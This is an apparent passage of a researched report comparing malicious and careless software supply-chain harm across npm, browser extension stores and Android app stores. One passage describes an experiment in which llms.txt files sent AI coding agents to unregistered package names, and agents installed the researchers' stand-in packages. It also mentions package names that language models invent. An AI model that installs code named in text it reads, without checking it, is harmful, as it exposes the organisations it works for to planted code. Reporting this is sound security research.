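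Fixes spread less reliably than flaws do. An author usually tells npm which versions of another package are acceptable, for example any version 6, and npm picks one from that range. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a package that programs use to compare version numbers, fixed a flaw in version 7.5.2, but programs that asked for version 6 could not get the fix until 6.3.1 came out a month later. If an author has stopped updating a package in the middle of the chain, users further along may never get a fix.

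semver also shows why a count of affected packages says little about danger. According to Santos-Grueiro, it has about a billion downloads a week. The flaw let a specially written version number keep the program busy for so long that it stopped responding. But programs mostly use semver on version numbers that their own developers wrote, and an attacker who cannot supply the text cannot trigger the flaw.

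Researchers have measured how often programs install flawed code but never use it. *Towards Smoother Library Migrations* (Zapata, Kula et al., 2018) inspected 60 projects that used npm packages with one of three serious vulnerabilities. Up to 73.3% of those still on an outdated version were safe because they never used the vulnerable function. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) studied three million packages in Maven, the main registry for Java. Around a third counted as vulnerable when indirect dependencies were included, but fewer than 1% contained a path by which the program could run the flawed code.

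The npm sample was small, and Java programs are easier to trace than JavaScript ones, so neither percentage applies directly to npm today. But both suggest that a list of vulnerable dependencies greatly overstates the number of programs at risk. Even when a program can reach the flawed code, it is at risk only if an attacker can send that code harmful input.

Attackers ignore most published software flaws, so most probably never hurt anyone. *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 in software of all kinds, and found evidence of real attacks on about 5.5% of them. The true share is higher to the extent that attacks went unseen.

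### React2Shell

A few flaws meet every condition. React, a widely used JavaScript library for building web pages, has a feature called React Server Components that lets a visitor's browser ask the website's server to run certain functions. The browser packs the request's data into text, and the server unpacks it.

The unpacking code followed references inside that text without properly checking where they led. An attacker could point them to a built-in part of JavaScript that runs text as code. This is essentially the mistake in the calculator skill, except that anyone on the internet could send the input. A single request without a password was enough to take control of the server.

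Many sites were vulnerable even though their developers had not chosen anything risky. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, included the faulty code, so a new site with the standard settings was open to attack. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November 2025, and the React team published it with fixes on 3 December as CVE-2025-55182. Others soon called it React2Shell.

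Amazon's security team saw groups linked to China trying to exploit it within hours. By 5 December the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed machines, had counted more than 77,000 vulnerable addresses, and researchers at Palo Alto Networks knew of more than 30 breached organisations. Attackers installed backdoors and programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. Verizon found that most organisations take weeks to install fixes, which was too slow to prevent these attacks.

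The rush to defend against React2Shell also caused damage. On 5 December, the internet company Cloudflare changed how its network inspects incoming requests so it could block the attacks. The change triggered an old bug, and for about 25 minutes customers who carried 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic received errors. No attacker caused the outage, but it would not have happened without the mistake in React that attackers exploited to breach servers.

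### Abandoned names and unregistered packages

Other mistakes create an opening, and the harm depends on whether an attacker finds it before someone fixes it. Trusted publishing itself contained such an opening. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes how an author tells npm which GitHub repository and which release procedure may publish a package.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that npm identified the repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub also gives each repository. If an author renamed or deleted the repository, or moved it to another account, the old name could become free. Anyone could then create a repository with that name, add a file with the right filename and publish new versions of the author's package. Researchers at Bloom Security tested the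 whole attack on a package of their own.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages open to this attack, with over a million downloads a month between them. That averages under a thousand each, so the exposure was small next to that of axios or keyv. Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced the fix on 2 October. One of Bloom's researchers said nobody knows whether attackers exploited the problem in the meantime.

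If someone did, the package would be a hijacked component, and most of the carelessness would be npm's, because the package authors only renamed or deleted a project. A count of components would include 1,500 for this flaw, while a count of actual incidents would include zero or an unknown number.

Companies' own documentation creates a similar opening. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file with instructions and documentation for AI systems. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers in Israel collected 8,265 such files from 6,214 websites of defence contractors and large companies. In 120 of the files, each on a different site, the instructions pointed to a package or web address that nobody had registered.

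The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company reported back within an hour, and a few dozen more reports followed. The reports listed the programs that had started each installation, including coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research.

Until somebody registers the missing name, the worst result is a failed installation. Once a hostile person registers it, the package is a planted component that a respectable company has recommended. The usual advice to follow official documentation doesn't help here, and a scanner would find no hostile text in the company's instructions. The experiment shows that agents install such packages in practice, but not that criminals have used the method.

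Language models also make up package names, and Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, notes that attackers can register those too. All these mistakes have more chances to cause harm because agents install a lot of code. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). It also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the packages open to takeover. Bloom sells protection against such installations, but its estimate comes from monitoring at dozens of organisations.

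### What each measure shows

The invented skill store had a figure for every measure of harm, but the figures for npm and PyPI are partial and come from different years and different parts of the registries.

| Measure | Malicious packages | Careless flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Components | About 5,400 on npm in eleven months | Up to 40% of npm packages relied on flawed code in 2018 |
| Exposure | Two billion monthly installs for the packages in one worm | A billion weekly downloads for semver alone |
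| Realised incidents | 19 organisations in the axios hijack | More than 30 organisations in the first days of React2Shell |
| Losses | $16.8 million across four incidents | Mostly undisclosed |

Carelessness affects far more components than malice does, and this would be true even if the share of npm packages with known flaws had fallen by nine-tenths since 2018. Exposure is in the billions for both causes. The incident figures are too close and too incomplete to rank the two. React2Shell also counts partly toward each, because programmers introduced the flaw by mistake and criminals exploited it.

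The axios hijack allows a rough guess at how often a download led to a confirmed victim. If the malicious versions stayed up for the median 3.1 hours, people downloaded axios about 1.8 million times in that period, which gives one confirmed victim per 100,000 downloads. The real rate among people who received the malicious code must be higher, because many of those downloads fetched older, safe versions and some victims surely kept quiet or never noticed. For React2Shell, the early figures give one breached organisation per 2,600 vulnerable addresses. The two rates don't show which cause is more dangerous per installation, because one is measured per download and the other per address.

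The record is weakest on financial losses. Malik examined more than 400 supply-chain incidents from January to July 2026 and found verified losses for four. Those losses total more than $16.8 million, most of it from the Trust Wallet theft, a $5.1 million wire fraud and a $3.1 million theft through the website of the betting market Polymarket. Only about half of the incidents with a known channel came through npm, so some of these losses may be unrelated to package registries.

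The record omits several kinds of loss. After the August worm, the security firm Wiz advised anyone who had installed a malicious version to rebuild the affected machines and replace every password and key on them. That work takes days even if the thieves never use what they stole, and Malik's total of publicly reported losses leaves it out. Stolen keys may also cause thefts months later that nobody traces to a package. For carelessness, the missing losses include the hours developers spend installing fixes for flaws that no attacker could have reached. Advisories and malware counts also omit harm that involves no attacker, so failures like left-pad become known only when they are large enough to make the news.

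## Reading the record of browser extension stores

Unlike an npm package, which runs with all of its user's privileges, a browser extension runs within limits that the browser enforces. Google designed Chrome's limits on the assumption that extension authors mean well but write flawed code, which researchers call "benign-but-buggy". It built Chrome's own defences against carelessness and left malice largely to the store's reviewers, so the store's record is directly relevant to how to divide effort between the two.

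### A design for careless authors

Around 2010, Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. About one in three Firefox users had at least one installed. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) argued in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* that extension developers usually had good intentions but little security expertise, and that malicious websites could exploit their bugs. They examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges and 76% used more powerful browser functions than their tasks required.

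Google adopted the alternative that Barth and colleagues proposed. Developers of Chrome extensions have to list the permissions each extension needs in a file called the manifest. An extension that defines a word when the user double-clicks on it, for example, might list access to one dictionary website. An attacker who exploits a bug in the extension cannot add to the list.

The author must also split the code in two. A content script works on the web page, where it reads the word and displays the definition. The core extension holds the permissions and contacts the dictionary but doesn't interact with web pages directly. The two parts run separately and communicate through messages. With this privilege separation, a hostile page that takes over the content script still lacks the extension's permissions.

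Chrome also separates the content script from the page's own code, an arrangement called isolated worlds. Both can read and change what the page displays, but neither can access the other's functions or variables.

### How well each protection held

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed the 50 most popular Chrome extensions and 50 chosen at random. They read the code, watched the network traffic and confirmed each flaw by building an attack. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. The popular extensions were no safer, with flaws in 22 of them compared with 18 of the random ones.

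Isolated worlds worked best, with only three extensions having flaws in their content scripts. In six extensions, the content script inserted untrusted text into a page as if it were part of the page's code. Because of isolation, this mistake put the website at risk rather than the content script.

Privilege separation was therefore rarely needed. To see whether it would have worked as a second barrier, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken over the content scripts of 61 extensions that had no such flaw. In 38% of them, the attacker could have used some of the core's permissions by sending it messages, because the developer had written the core to act on those messages. The core of AdBlock, an extension that hides advertisements, would run any function the content script named, including one that runs text as code.

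Permissions limited the damage in about half of the serious cases. Twenty-seven extensions had flaws in the core, which let an attacker do everything the extension could do. In 44% of these the attacker could still read and change the user's data on every website. Another 30% exposed private information such as browsing history, and the remaining 26% exposed little or nothing.

The design gave much less protection against attackers on the network. Of the 50 flaws in extension cores, 44 came from content that the extension fetched over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same public Wi-Fi could alter it. Carlini and colleagues also found 31 extensions with a flaw that the author could easily have avoided by using an encrypted connection where one existed, or by inserting text as plain text.

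They therefore recommended bans instead of advice. Banning both scripts loaded over unencrypted connections and scripts written directly into an extension's pages would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. The ban on scripts inside pages would have broken 79% of the extensions until developers moved some code into separate files. Partly because of this research, Google made a policy of this kind compulsory for extensions that used new features from Chrome 18 onwards.

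Asking developers to fix their code worked less well. Carlini and colleagues reached the developers of 32 flawed extensions. By February 2012, 19 had fixed the problems and seven had acknowledged them without fully fixing them. Two of the unfixed extensions were Google's own. Several developers had meanwhile added new flaws.

### What the design does about a hostile author

Carlini and colleagues excluded malicious extensions because stopping them "requires completely different tactics", such as warnings, user education and scans of the store. The mechanisms they studied do little against a malicious extension. Isolated worlds protects an extension from web pages, but doesn't stop it from attacking them. Privilege separation achieves nothing when the same hostile person writes both halves of the extension. Permissions help only if the user reads the list and declines.

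Heule, Rifkin and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* (2015), objected to the whole extension model because browsers trust extensions with far more than they trust websites with, even though strangers write both. They checked the manifests of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions and found that more than 71% triggered a warning that the extension could "read and change all your data on the websites you visit", as did 88% of the top 50.

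Heule and colleagues partly blamed Chrome's rules for extensions requesting more permissions than they need. If an update asks for a new permission, Chrome disables the extension until the user approves. Developers who don't want to lose users this way ask for extra permissions at the start. Users then see the same alarming warning on most popular extensions and learn to click through it.

Some extensions do need this access. An ad blocker, for example, has to work on every page. Heule and colleagues did not check how many of the 500 used what they requested. But broad access also weakens the defence against careless developers, because a flaw in an extension that can read every website exposes every website. Carlini and colleagues found that permissions limited the harm many flaws could do, but half of the extensions they sampled were chosen at random. The benefit is probably smaller for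 the most popular extensions, which have most of the users.

Heule and colleagues outlined an alternative in which the browser would track data instead of asking for permission. Suppose an extension shows how many unread emails the user has. Once it reads anything from the mail site, the browser marks the extension and lets it send data only to that site, so even a hostile author could not get the emails out. If an extension must send data elsewhere, as a dictionary does, the user would select a word and pass it to the extension through a menu that the browser controls. The design was preliminary, and extensions that work on sensitive data in the background would still need special permission.

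### How many people had a bad extension

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, counted the users of malicious and of careless extensions in the same store. They used ChromeStats, a service that archives the store daily, because Google doesn't keep public copies of extensions it has removed.

| Kind of extension | Who identified it | Extensions | Users | Average users |
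|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Google, through removals from July 2020 to May 2023 | 10,426 | 280 million | 27,000 |
| Policy violation | Google, through removals in the same period | 15,404 | 63.3 million | 4,000 |
| Vulnerable | Academic researchers, in a scan in March 2021 | 184 | 2.9 million | 16,000 |

Malicious extensions had about 97 times as many users in total as vulnerable ones, but the average malicious extension had less than twice as many users as the average vulnerable one. Most of the gap comes from the number of extensions found in each group, which depends heavily on who was looking and for what.

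Google's reviewers searched for malware across the store for almost three years. The 184 vulnerable extensions come from one run of DoubleX, a program that looks for a single family of flaws, in which an extension mishandles messages from web pages. Hsu and colleagues believed that Google had no way to detect vulnerable extensions.

The 184 flawed extensions the tool found made up just over 0.1% of the store, whereas Carlini and colleagues found flaws in 40% of the sample they checked by hand. Chrome's later rules block some of those older flaws, so today's share is probably below 40%, but a tool that checks for one kind of mistake must miss many others. If flawed extensions had 16,000 users each, they would need to make up about 14% of the store to match the 280 million users of malware.

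A broader definition of carelessness reverses the ranking. Hsu and colleagues found that 31.5% of extensions, with almost 500 million users in total, contained a library with a publicly known vulnerability. As on npm, attackers cannot reach the flawed code in many of the programs that contain it, and Hsu and colleagues did not test how many of these extensions an attacker could exploit.

Guan (2025), in *An Empirical Study of JavaScript Inclusion Security Issues in Chrome Extensions*, got a similar result for 36,324 extensions, mostly collected in 2018. Nearly 22% used a vulnerable version of at least one of ten common libraries. Guan also found at most 33 cases of a more dangerous mistake, in which an extension loads a script from an address that an attacker could take over. Because this is a different flaw, the small number doesn't show that the outdated libraries were harmless. The number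 of people with an exploitable extension is therefore between 2.9 million and 500 million, a range that includes the malware figure.

The malware figure has problems too. It counts someone with two malicious extensions twice. It also leaves out people who had already uninstalled an extension, because the store counts only browsers active in the previous week and Hsu and colleagues used the last number on record. The count of extensions depends on a few accounts that published many of them. One account published 1,041 of the 10,426 malicious extensions, many of them wallpapers for new browser tabs with nearly identical code.

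Developers' publishing records support treating malicious and vulnerable extensions as separate groups. Developers who had published any malicious extensions had published almost five of them on average. Developers of vulnerable extensions published no more malware than other developers did, as one would expect if the vulnerabilities were mistakes.

Vulnerable extensions stayed in the store much longer than malicious ones. Malicious extensions were removed an average of 380 days after their last update, although one, TeleApp, stayed in the store for eight and a half years. The vulnerable versions had been available for an average of 1,248 days when Hsu and colleagues stopped counting, and many were still there. Two years after the researchers disclosed the flaws, at least 78 of the 184 vulnerable extensions remained in the store without any update, with more than 450,000 active users.

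Google can end exposure to malware by removing it, but a flawed extension usually stays in the store until its author publishes a fix. About 60% of the extensions there had never received an update.

### How well the store catches malice

Chrome's design doesn't stop hostile authors, so the store's review has to stop them. Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, tested how well it does this. They collected 366,617 extensions over four years and grouped those with similar settings and similar calls to browser functions. In groups where Google had removed at least one member, 17,021 extensions were still available. Across these groups, 86% of the extensions closely resembled one the store had already removed.

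Resemblance does not prove that an extension breaks the rules, and the grouping program was right on about 83% of the test pairs. But the pattern suggests that Google was not systematically comparing new submissions with those it had rejected. Moreno and colleagues also found 663 publishers who still had a suspect extension in the store after Google had removed several of their others.

The median malicious extension stayed in the store for 282 days, and the median extension that violated policy stayed for 743. Google removed only 13% of offending extensions within a month. By contrast, malicious releases of hijacked npm packages lasted a median of 3.1 hours. One likely reason is that hijacks of popular packages attract immediate attention, whereas a wallpaper extension that quietly records browsing does not.

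Google's labels are also uncertain evidence of intent. Moreno and colleagues found nearly identical wallpaper extensions that Google had labelled differently, some as malware and others as policy violations or minor policy violations. One group of about 1,200 extensions gathered 154 million users in two months, and Google classed almost all of them as minor violations. That is more than half of the malware total in Hsu's study, so relabelling this one group could change the comparison substantially. Moreno and colleagues also inspected 90 widely installed extensions that Google had labelled malware and found no clear reason for the label in 29 of them.

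*Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) compared Google's extension store with Microsoft's store for its Edge browser. Edge can run almost any Chrome extension, and many developers publish in both stores. The researchers looked for Edge versions of extensions that Google had removed as malware, and confirmed by hand that 13 were malicious. When the study ended in March 2025, 11 of these were still available, with almost 134,000 users, an average of 551 days after Google had removed the Chrome versions.

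One of these was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the cookies that keep a user logged in to Facebook and sent them to an outside server. Its author updated it twice on Edge shortly after Google removed it from Chrome.

When Chaudhry and colleagues reported seven of the extensions to Microsoft in December 2025, the company removed five within a day, so the stores could have caught them earlier by sharing their removals. The developers were malicious, but much of the time users were exposed resulted from the two stores' carelessness in not sharing this information.

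Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that returned to Google's Chrome store after Google had removed them as malware. They also found that 72% of all removals from the store had no published reason, so in those cases it is impossible to tell whether Google removed the extension or its author withdrew it.

Google has tried to make reviewing easier. The third version of its manifest format, released in November 2020, requires an extension to contain all its code, so that an author cannot show reviewers harmless code and have the extension download different code later. But hostile authors have adapted. Moreno and colleagues found that 40% of the extensions Google removed as malware already used the new format, a higher share than among those removed for other reasons. An extension can still download instructions in the form of data, such as a list of websites to target.

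### How attackers hijacked Cyberhaven

Cyberhaven makes data-leak prevention software, including a Chrome extension. In December 2024, attackers emailed its public support address, as they did with many other extension developers. According to Cyberhaven (2024), an employee followed a link in the email to a genuine Google page and approved an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension", which gave the attackers permission to publish in the store on the company's behalf. The attackers did not need the employee's password, and Google did not ask for a second proof of identity, even though the employee had turned on that protection.

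The attackers copied Cyberhaven's extension, added their own code and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. It passed Google's security review, and Chrome installed it automatically. It reached about 400,000 users, according to RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions*. The malicious code fetched its list of targets from the attackers' server. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. If the user was logged in, the code sent the attackers an access token and details of the user's advertising accounts. It also watched for the QR codes that Facebook might display as a security check.

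The malicious version was active for about 25 hours, according to *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024). Chrome's permissions did not protect customers, because software that prevents data leaks already needs broad access to what its users see.

Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that the same campaign may have hijacked more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total. It also describes two careless practices at the company, which let employees give outside applications access to their accounts without approval and gave several senior developers permanent access to the store account. Cyberhaven ended both and planned to let customers control when they receive updates.

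### Losses at Trust Wallet

On 24 December 2025, exactly a year after the Cyberhaven attack, attackers published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's browser extension. This led to the $8.5 million theft that Malik linked to the Shai-Hulud worm. Trust Wallet says the worm had probably exposed its source code and Chrome store key a month earlier. The key let the attackers submit version 2.68 to Google without going through the company's internal checks, and the store released it automatically once it passed review.

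The attackers emptied 2,520 wallets, taking an average of about $3,400 from each. Trust Wallet decided to repay the victims and received more than 5,000 claims. If the company had counted thefts from these claims instead of the public record of transactions, its total would have been about twice the true number.

In both hijacks, the companies and their suppliers were careless in guarding access, rather than in writing the extension's code. Attackers may also exploit code flaws without anyone noticing. A website can take advantage of a flawed extension without changing anything in the store, so researchers who compare versions or track removals would see no trace of it. Chrome's protections may also have made such attacks too difficult to be worth the trouble.

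### Extensions that turned hostile

Attackers can also build their own user base. In December 2025 the firm Koi Security described a group it named ShadyPanda, whose extensions for Chrome and Edge had gained 4.3 million installations over seven years. TechRadar's *4.3 million have installed this malicious browser extension on Chrome and Edge* puts the number of extensions at 145. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, five of them had behaved normally since 2018. In mid-2024 an update made them download new code every hour, and they began recording every website their users visited.

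The Hacker News (2025) reported that these five had about 300,000 installations and that Google had featured and verified one of them, Clean Master. If ShadyPanda controlled the extensions in 2018, the hostile updates were planted by the extensions' own publisher, like the colors.js release. The extensions were hijacked, like event-stream, if ShadyPanda acquired them later from honest developers. A review in 2018 would have found nothing wrong in either case.

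Google's badges were also a poor guide in another case that month. Researchers found two extensions that secretly collected users' conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. One of them, with 600,000 downloads, carried the store's "Featured" badge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026).

The 2026 cases differ widely in how many people they reached and how much they could harm each one. *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, August 2026) described extensions that could empty cryptocurrency wallets and steal passwords. The extensions had about 80,000 users, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026).

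A much larger group came to light in October. Arntz (2026), in *Fake PDF and search tools hijacked searches for 13.4 million Chrome users*, reported on 319 extensions that sent people's searches through the operators' servers, where the operators could read them. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*, describes the motive as revenue. The operators disguised the extensions as useful tools, so the extensions belong with the planted components. Most of the 13.4 million users probably lost some privacy but no money, while the attack on Trust Wallet took an average of $3,400 from each of 2,520 wallets.

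## Reading the record of mobile app stores

Chrome's designers assumed that extension authors meant well, but according to *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011), Android's designers assumed that any app might be buggy or hostile. Android therefore runs each app in a sandbox and requires permission for it to reach anything outside.

### Permissions that apps do not need

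Felt and colleagues tested whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. Google's documentation was too incomplete to check against, so they modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests on its functions. Their tool, Stowaway, then identified the functions each app used and compared the permissions those functions required with the ones the app requested.

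The analysis tool Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) for requesting unnecessary permissions. A manual check of 40 other apps confirmed 17 of the 18 that Stowaway had flagged. Among the apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had only one.

Most of the causes Felt and colleagues could identify were honest mistakes. The documentation listed permission requirements for 78 functions, but their tests found 1,259 that had them. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which has its own permission. Some developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing. Developers also had a reason to ask for too much on purpose because, as in Chrome, an update that requested new permissions would not install automatically.

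Google stopped 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025, down from 1.3 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. The drop suggests that developers are following the rules more closely, though Google may also have changed what it counts.

### Broken encryption

Before an app sends a password to a server, it should check the server's certificate, a signed statement of the server's identity. The app has to confirm that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the certificate names the right server. If it skips either check, someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can pose as the server and read what the user sends.

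In 2012, researchers examined 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 1,074 (8%) contained code that might accept a false certificate. They then attacked 100 potentially vulnerable apps through a hotspot they controlled and succeeded with 41, capturing logins for Facebook, email and cloud storage. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide says faulty code may be harmless because many developers turn off the certificate check while testing an app, and the released version never runs that code.

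Popular apps had the same problem. *Danger is my middle name* (2015) tested 100 apps with at least ten million downloads each, and 32 accepted any certificate.

Mistakes in encrypting data were even more common. Egele, Brumley and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), found that 10,327 of the 11,748 apps that used Android's encryption functions, or 88%, made at least one mistake. As with outdated libraries on npm, far fewer of these apps are open to attack. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a later study that reverse-engineered 28 flagged apps and found 14 vulnerable, some only to an attacker who already had extra privileges on the phone.

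All of this research measured what an attacker could do. An attacker with a fake hotspot also has to be near the victims, which limits how many people one careless app can expose at a time.

### Private data on open servers

A mistake on a developer's server has no such limit. Many apps store user data in Firebase, a Google service where the developer sets rules for who can read it. Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users that passes questions to models such as ChatGPT and Claude, had rules that let strangers read the data. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reported that a security researcher had accessed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.

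Accounts of the mistake differ slightly. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* says the rules were public, so anyone could read or delete data without a password. Cyber Security News' *AI Chat App Exposes 300 Million Messages from 25 Million Users* says the developer had left in place default settings that let anyone register as an "authenticated" user.

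Users had treated the app as a private place to write, and the researcher found their full chat histories, including discussions of illegal activities and requests for help with suicide. If only the researcher read them, this was exposure rather than realised harm. But if a criminal copied them first, the flaw was exploited, and users could face blackmail years later without knowing where the information came from.

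Similar mistakes keep appearing. IntelFusions' *Password left in Applebee's app exposed customer data* (2026) describes an Android app from the restaurant chain Applebee's that contained the password to a customer database with names, birth dates and phone numbers. Robert Wiggins discovered the password with the help of AI but could not find a suitable way to report it to the company. Applebee's fixed the problem on 29 October, and its parent company says it has found no evidence of unauthorised access.

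Some developers don't fix the problem even after a warning. The founder of an app for quitting pornography told the news site 404 Media that the app had exposed no sensitive information. The reporter then created an account, and a researcher could see it in the app's open database.

The phone's sandbox does not protect data that users have already sent to a developer. A store reviewer who examines only the app would also miss the server's settings. A scan could have found Applebee's password, though, because it was inside the app.

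### Harmful apps on real phones

There are records of which malicious apps people had installed. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) covers 12 million Android devices that ran a security company's antivirus software between June and September 2019. It counts an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. This definition covers both malware and "potentially unwanted programs", such as apps with abusive advertising.

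Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices had at least one unwanted app and 11.2% had malware. Programs built to take money directly were much rarer. Banking trojans, which steal bank logins, appeared on about 30,000 devices, or one in 400, and ransomware on 31,000. The true number for banking trojans is probably higher, because antivirus programs cannot always identify the type of malware they catch.

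Google's figures are far lower. *Introducing the Android Ecosystem Security Transparency Report* (Woloz and Liderman, 2018) reported harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play, and 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. Google counted devices that had a harmful app at the time of a routine scan, whereas Kotzias and colleagues counted any encounter over four months. Google also used its own definition of harm, and since 2019 it has left out apps that fake clicks on advertisements.

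Banking trojans do get into the official store. heise online reports that an investigation of one called Anatsa in August 2025 found 77 apps on Google Play with 19 million installations. Installations don't measure how many people lost money, since a banking trojan can steal money only from people who use a bank it targets.

### What Google and Apple blocked

The two companies publish much more about what they stopped than about what users lost. Google says it kept 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off Google Play in 2025, compared with 2.36 million in 2024, and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. It also blocked 266 million risky installation attempts outside the store.

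Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that reviewers examined more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over two million. Most of those rejections can't be read as attacks. Apple attributes 443,000 to privacy violations, 371,000 to spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden features. These are less than half of the total, and a privacy violation may be an honest mistake.

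The $2.2 billion is the amount Apple says it stopped criminals from taking, not an amount lost, and part of it comes from blocking stolen credit cards rather than harmful apps. Figures for blocked attempts can rise because criminals try more often or because the store gets better at detecting them. Neither company's annual figures include losses from apps that got through, which are needed to compare the harm from malice with the harm from carelessness.

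### Hostile libraries inside honest apps

Some harmful apps come from developers who did not know they were publishing hostile code. The most widespread malware that Kotzias and colleagues found was Necro, which downloads and installs other malicious programs. It was on more than 680,000 devices, almost half of those with malware. One app that carried it was CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play. CamScanner's developers said the code had come with an advertising library from a company called AdHub.

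Advertising networks supply libraries that developers build into their apps to fetch and display ads. Android isolates apps from each other, but a library runs as part of its app and has all of the app's permissions. If a developer requests an unnecessary permission by mistake, hostile code in a library can therefore use it too.

CamScanner was a hijacked component, since its developers meant no harm and someone else's hostile code got into it. The library was a planted component if its supplier put Necro there, or another hijacked one if someone broke into the supplier. The app's developers may have been careless in accepting the library without testing what it did. Counting CamScanner as malice alone would miss the one step they could have changed. Kotzias and colleagues do not say how many of the 680,000 devices got Necro through a library, so the share of malware that fits this pattern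 is unknown.

Google said in its 2018 report, as quoted by the security writer Paganini, that it believed one developer had used an advertising network without knowing that the network pushed harmful apps.

Other libraries are harder to classify. Six of the 20 most common families of unwanted apps in the 2019 data were advertising libraries. Some collected users' locations or permanent phone identifiers, which breaks Google's rules. The suppliers did this deliberately, but the developers who added the libraries may have wanted only the advertising income.

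### What sandboxing and review changed

A malicious npm package can search a developer's whole machine for keys, but Android sandboxes its apps, so a hostile one has to trick the user into granting more access or find a flaw in Android itself. Most of the common families of unwanted app that Kotzias and colleagues found were for advertising rather than theft. The sandbox probably contributed to this, although advertising may just pay better on phones.

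Devices running newer versions of Android were also less likely to have a harmful app. The share with one fell from 0.66% on Android Lollipop to 0.06% on Android Pie, according to Security Affairs. Woloz and Liderman attribute the drop partly to better protections. But Pie had been out for only about three months when Google published the figures, so its users had little time to pick up harmful apps.

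Review stops some careless practices as well as hostile apps. Android accepts an update to an app only if the developer signs it with the same secret key as the original. Kotzias and colleagues found 1.8 million devices with apps signed with the test keys that come with Android's public source code, so anyone could sign a replacement for these apps. Google Play refuses apps signed this way, so they must have come from elsewhere.

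A review covers only the version that the reviewer sees. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for changing after approval in order to commit fraud. Such an app might have started as a calculator, in Apple's example. Apple does not say how many people had installed the apps. ShadyPanda used the same weakness in the browser stores, and strict review before publication did not remove it.

### Comparing stores with direct installation

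Sideloading means installing an app from outside the official store, for example from a website. Google (2025) said it had found over 50 times more malware from internet-sideloaded sources than on Google Play. By March 2026 the figure was over 90 times, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). Google uses this figure to justify a new rule requiring developers to verify their identity even if they publish outside Google Play. The rule took effect on 30 September for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google plans to extend it worldwide in 2027.

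The 90-fold figure does not mean that a sideloaded app is 90 times as likely to be harmful. Google does not say how many apps people installed from each source, and attackers can produce many slightly different copies of one malicious app. Other measures give much smaller gaps.

| Measure | Google Play | Other sources | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware found, 2026 (Google) | Not published | Not published | Over 90 |
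| Devices with a harmful app, 2018 (Woloz and Liderman) | 0.08% | 0.68% | 8.5 |
| App files that were unwanted, 2019 (Kotzias and colleagues) | 0.6% | 3.2% in other app stores | 5.3 |
| Share of unwanted installs divided by share of all installs, 2019 (Kotzias and colleagues) | 0.77 | 1.82 in other app stores | 2.4 |

The last two rows come from the same devices. The ratio shrinks because the third row counts each app file once, however many people installed it, while the fourth counts every installation. Google Play accounted for 87.2% of all installs and 67.5% of unwanted ones, so most unwanted installs still came through the safest large source. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) criticises the new rules for doing nothing about malware in Google's own store.
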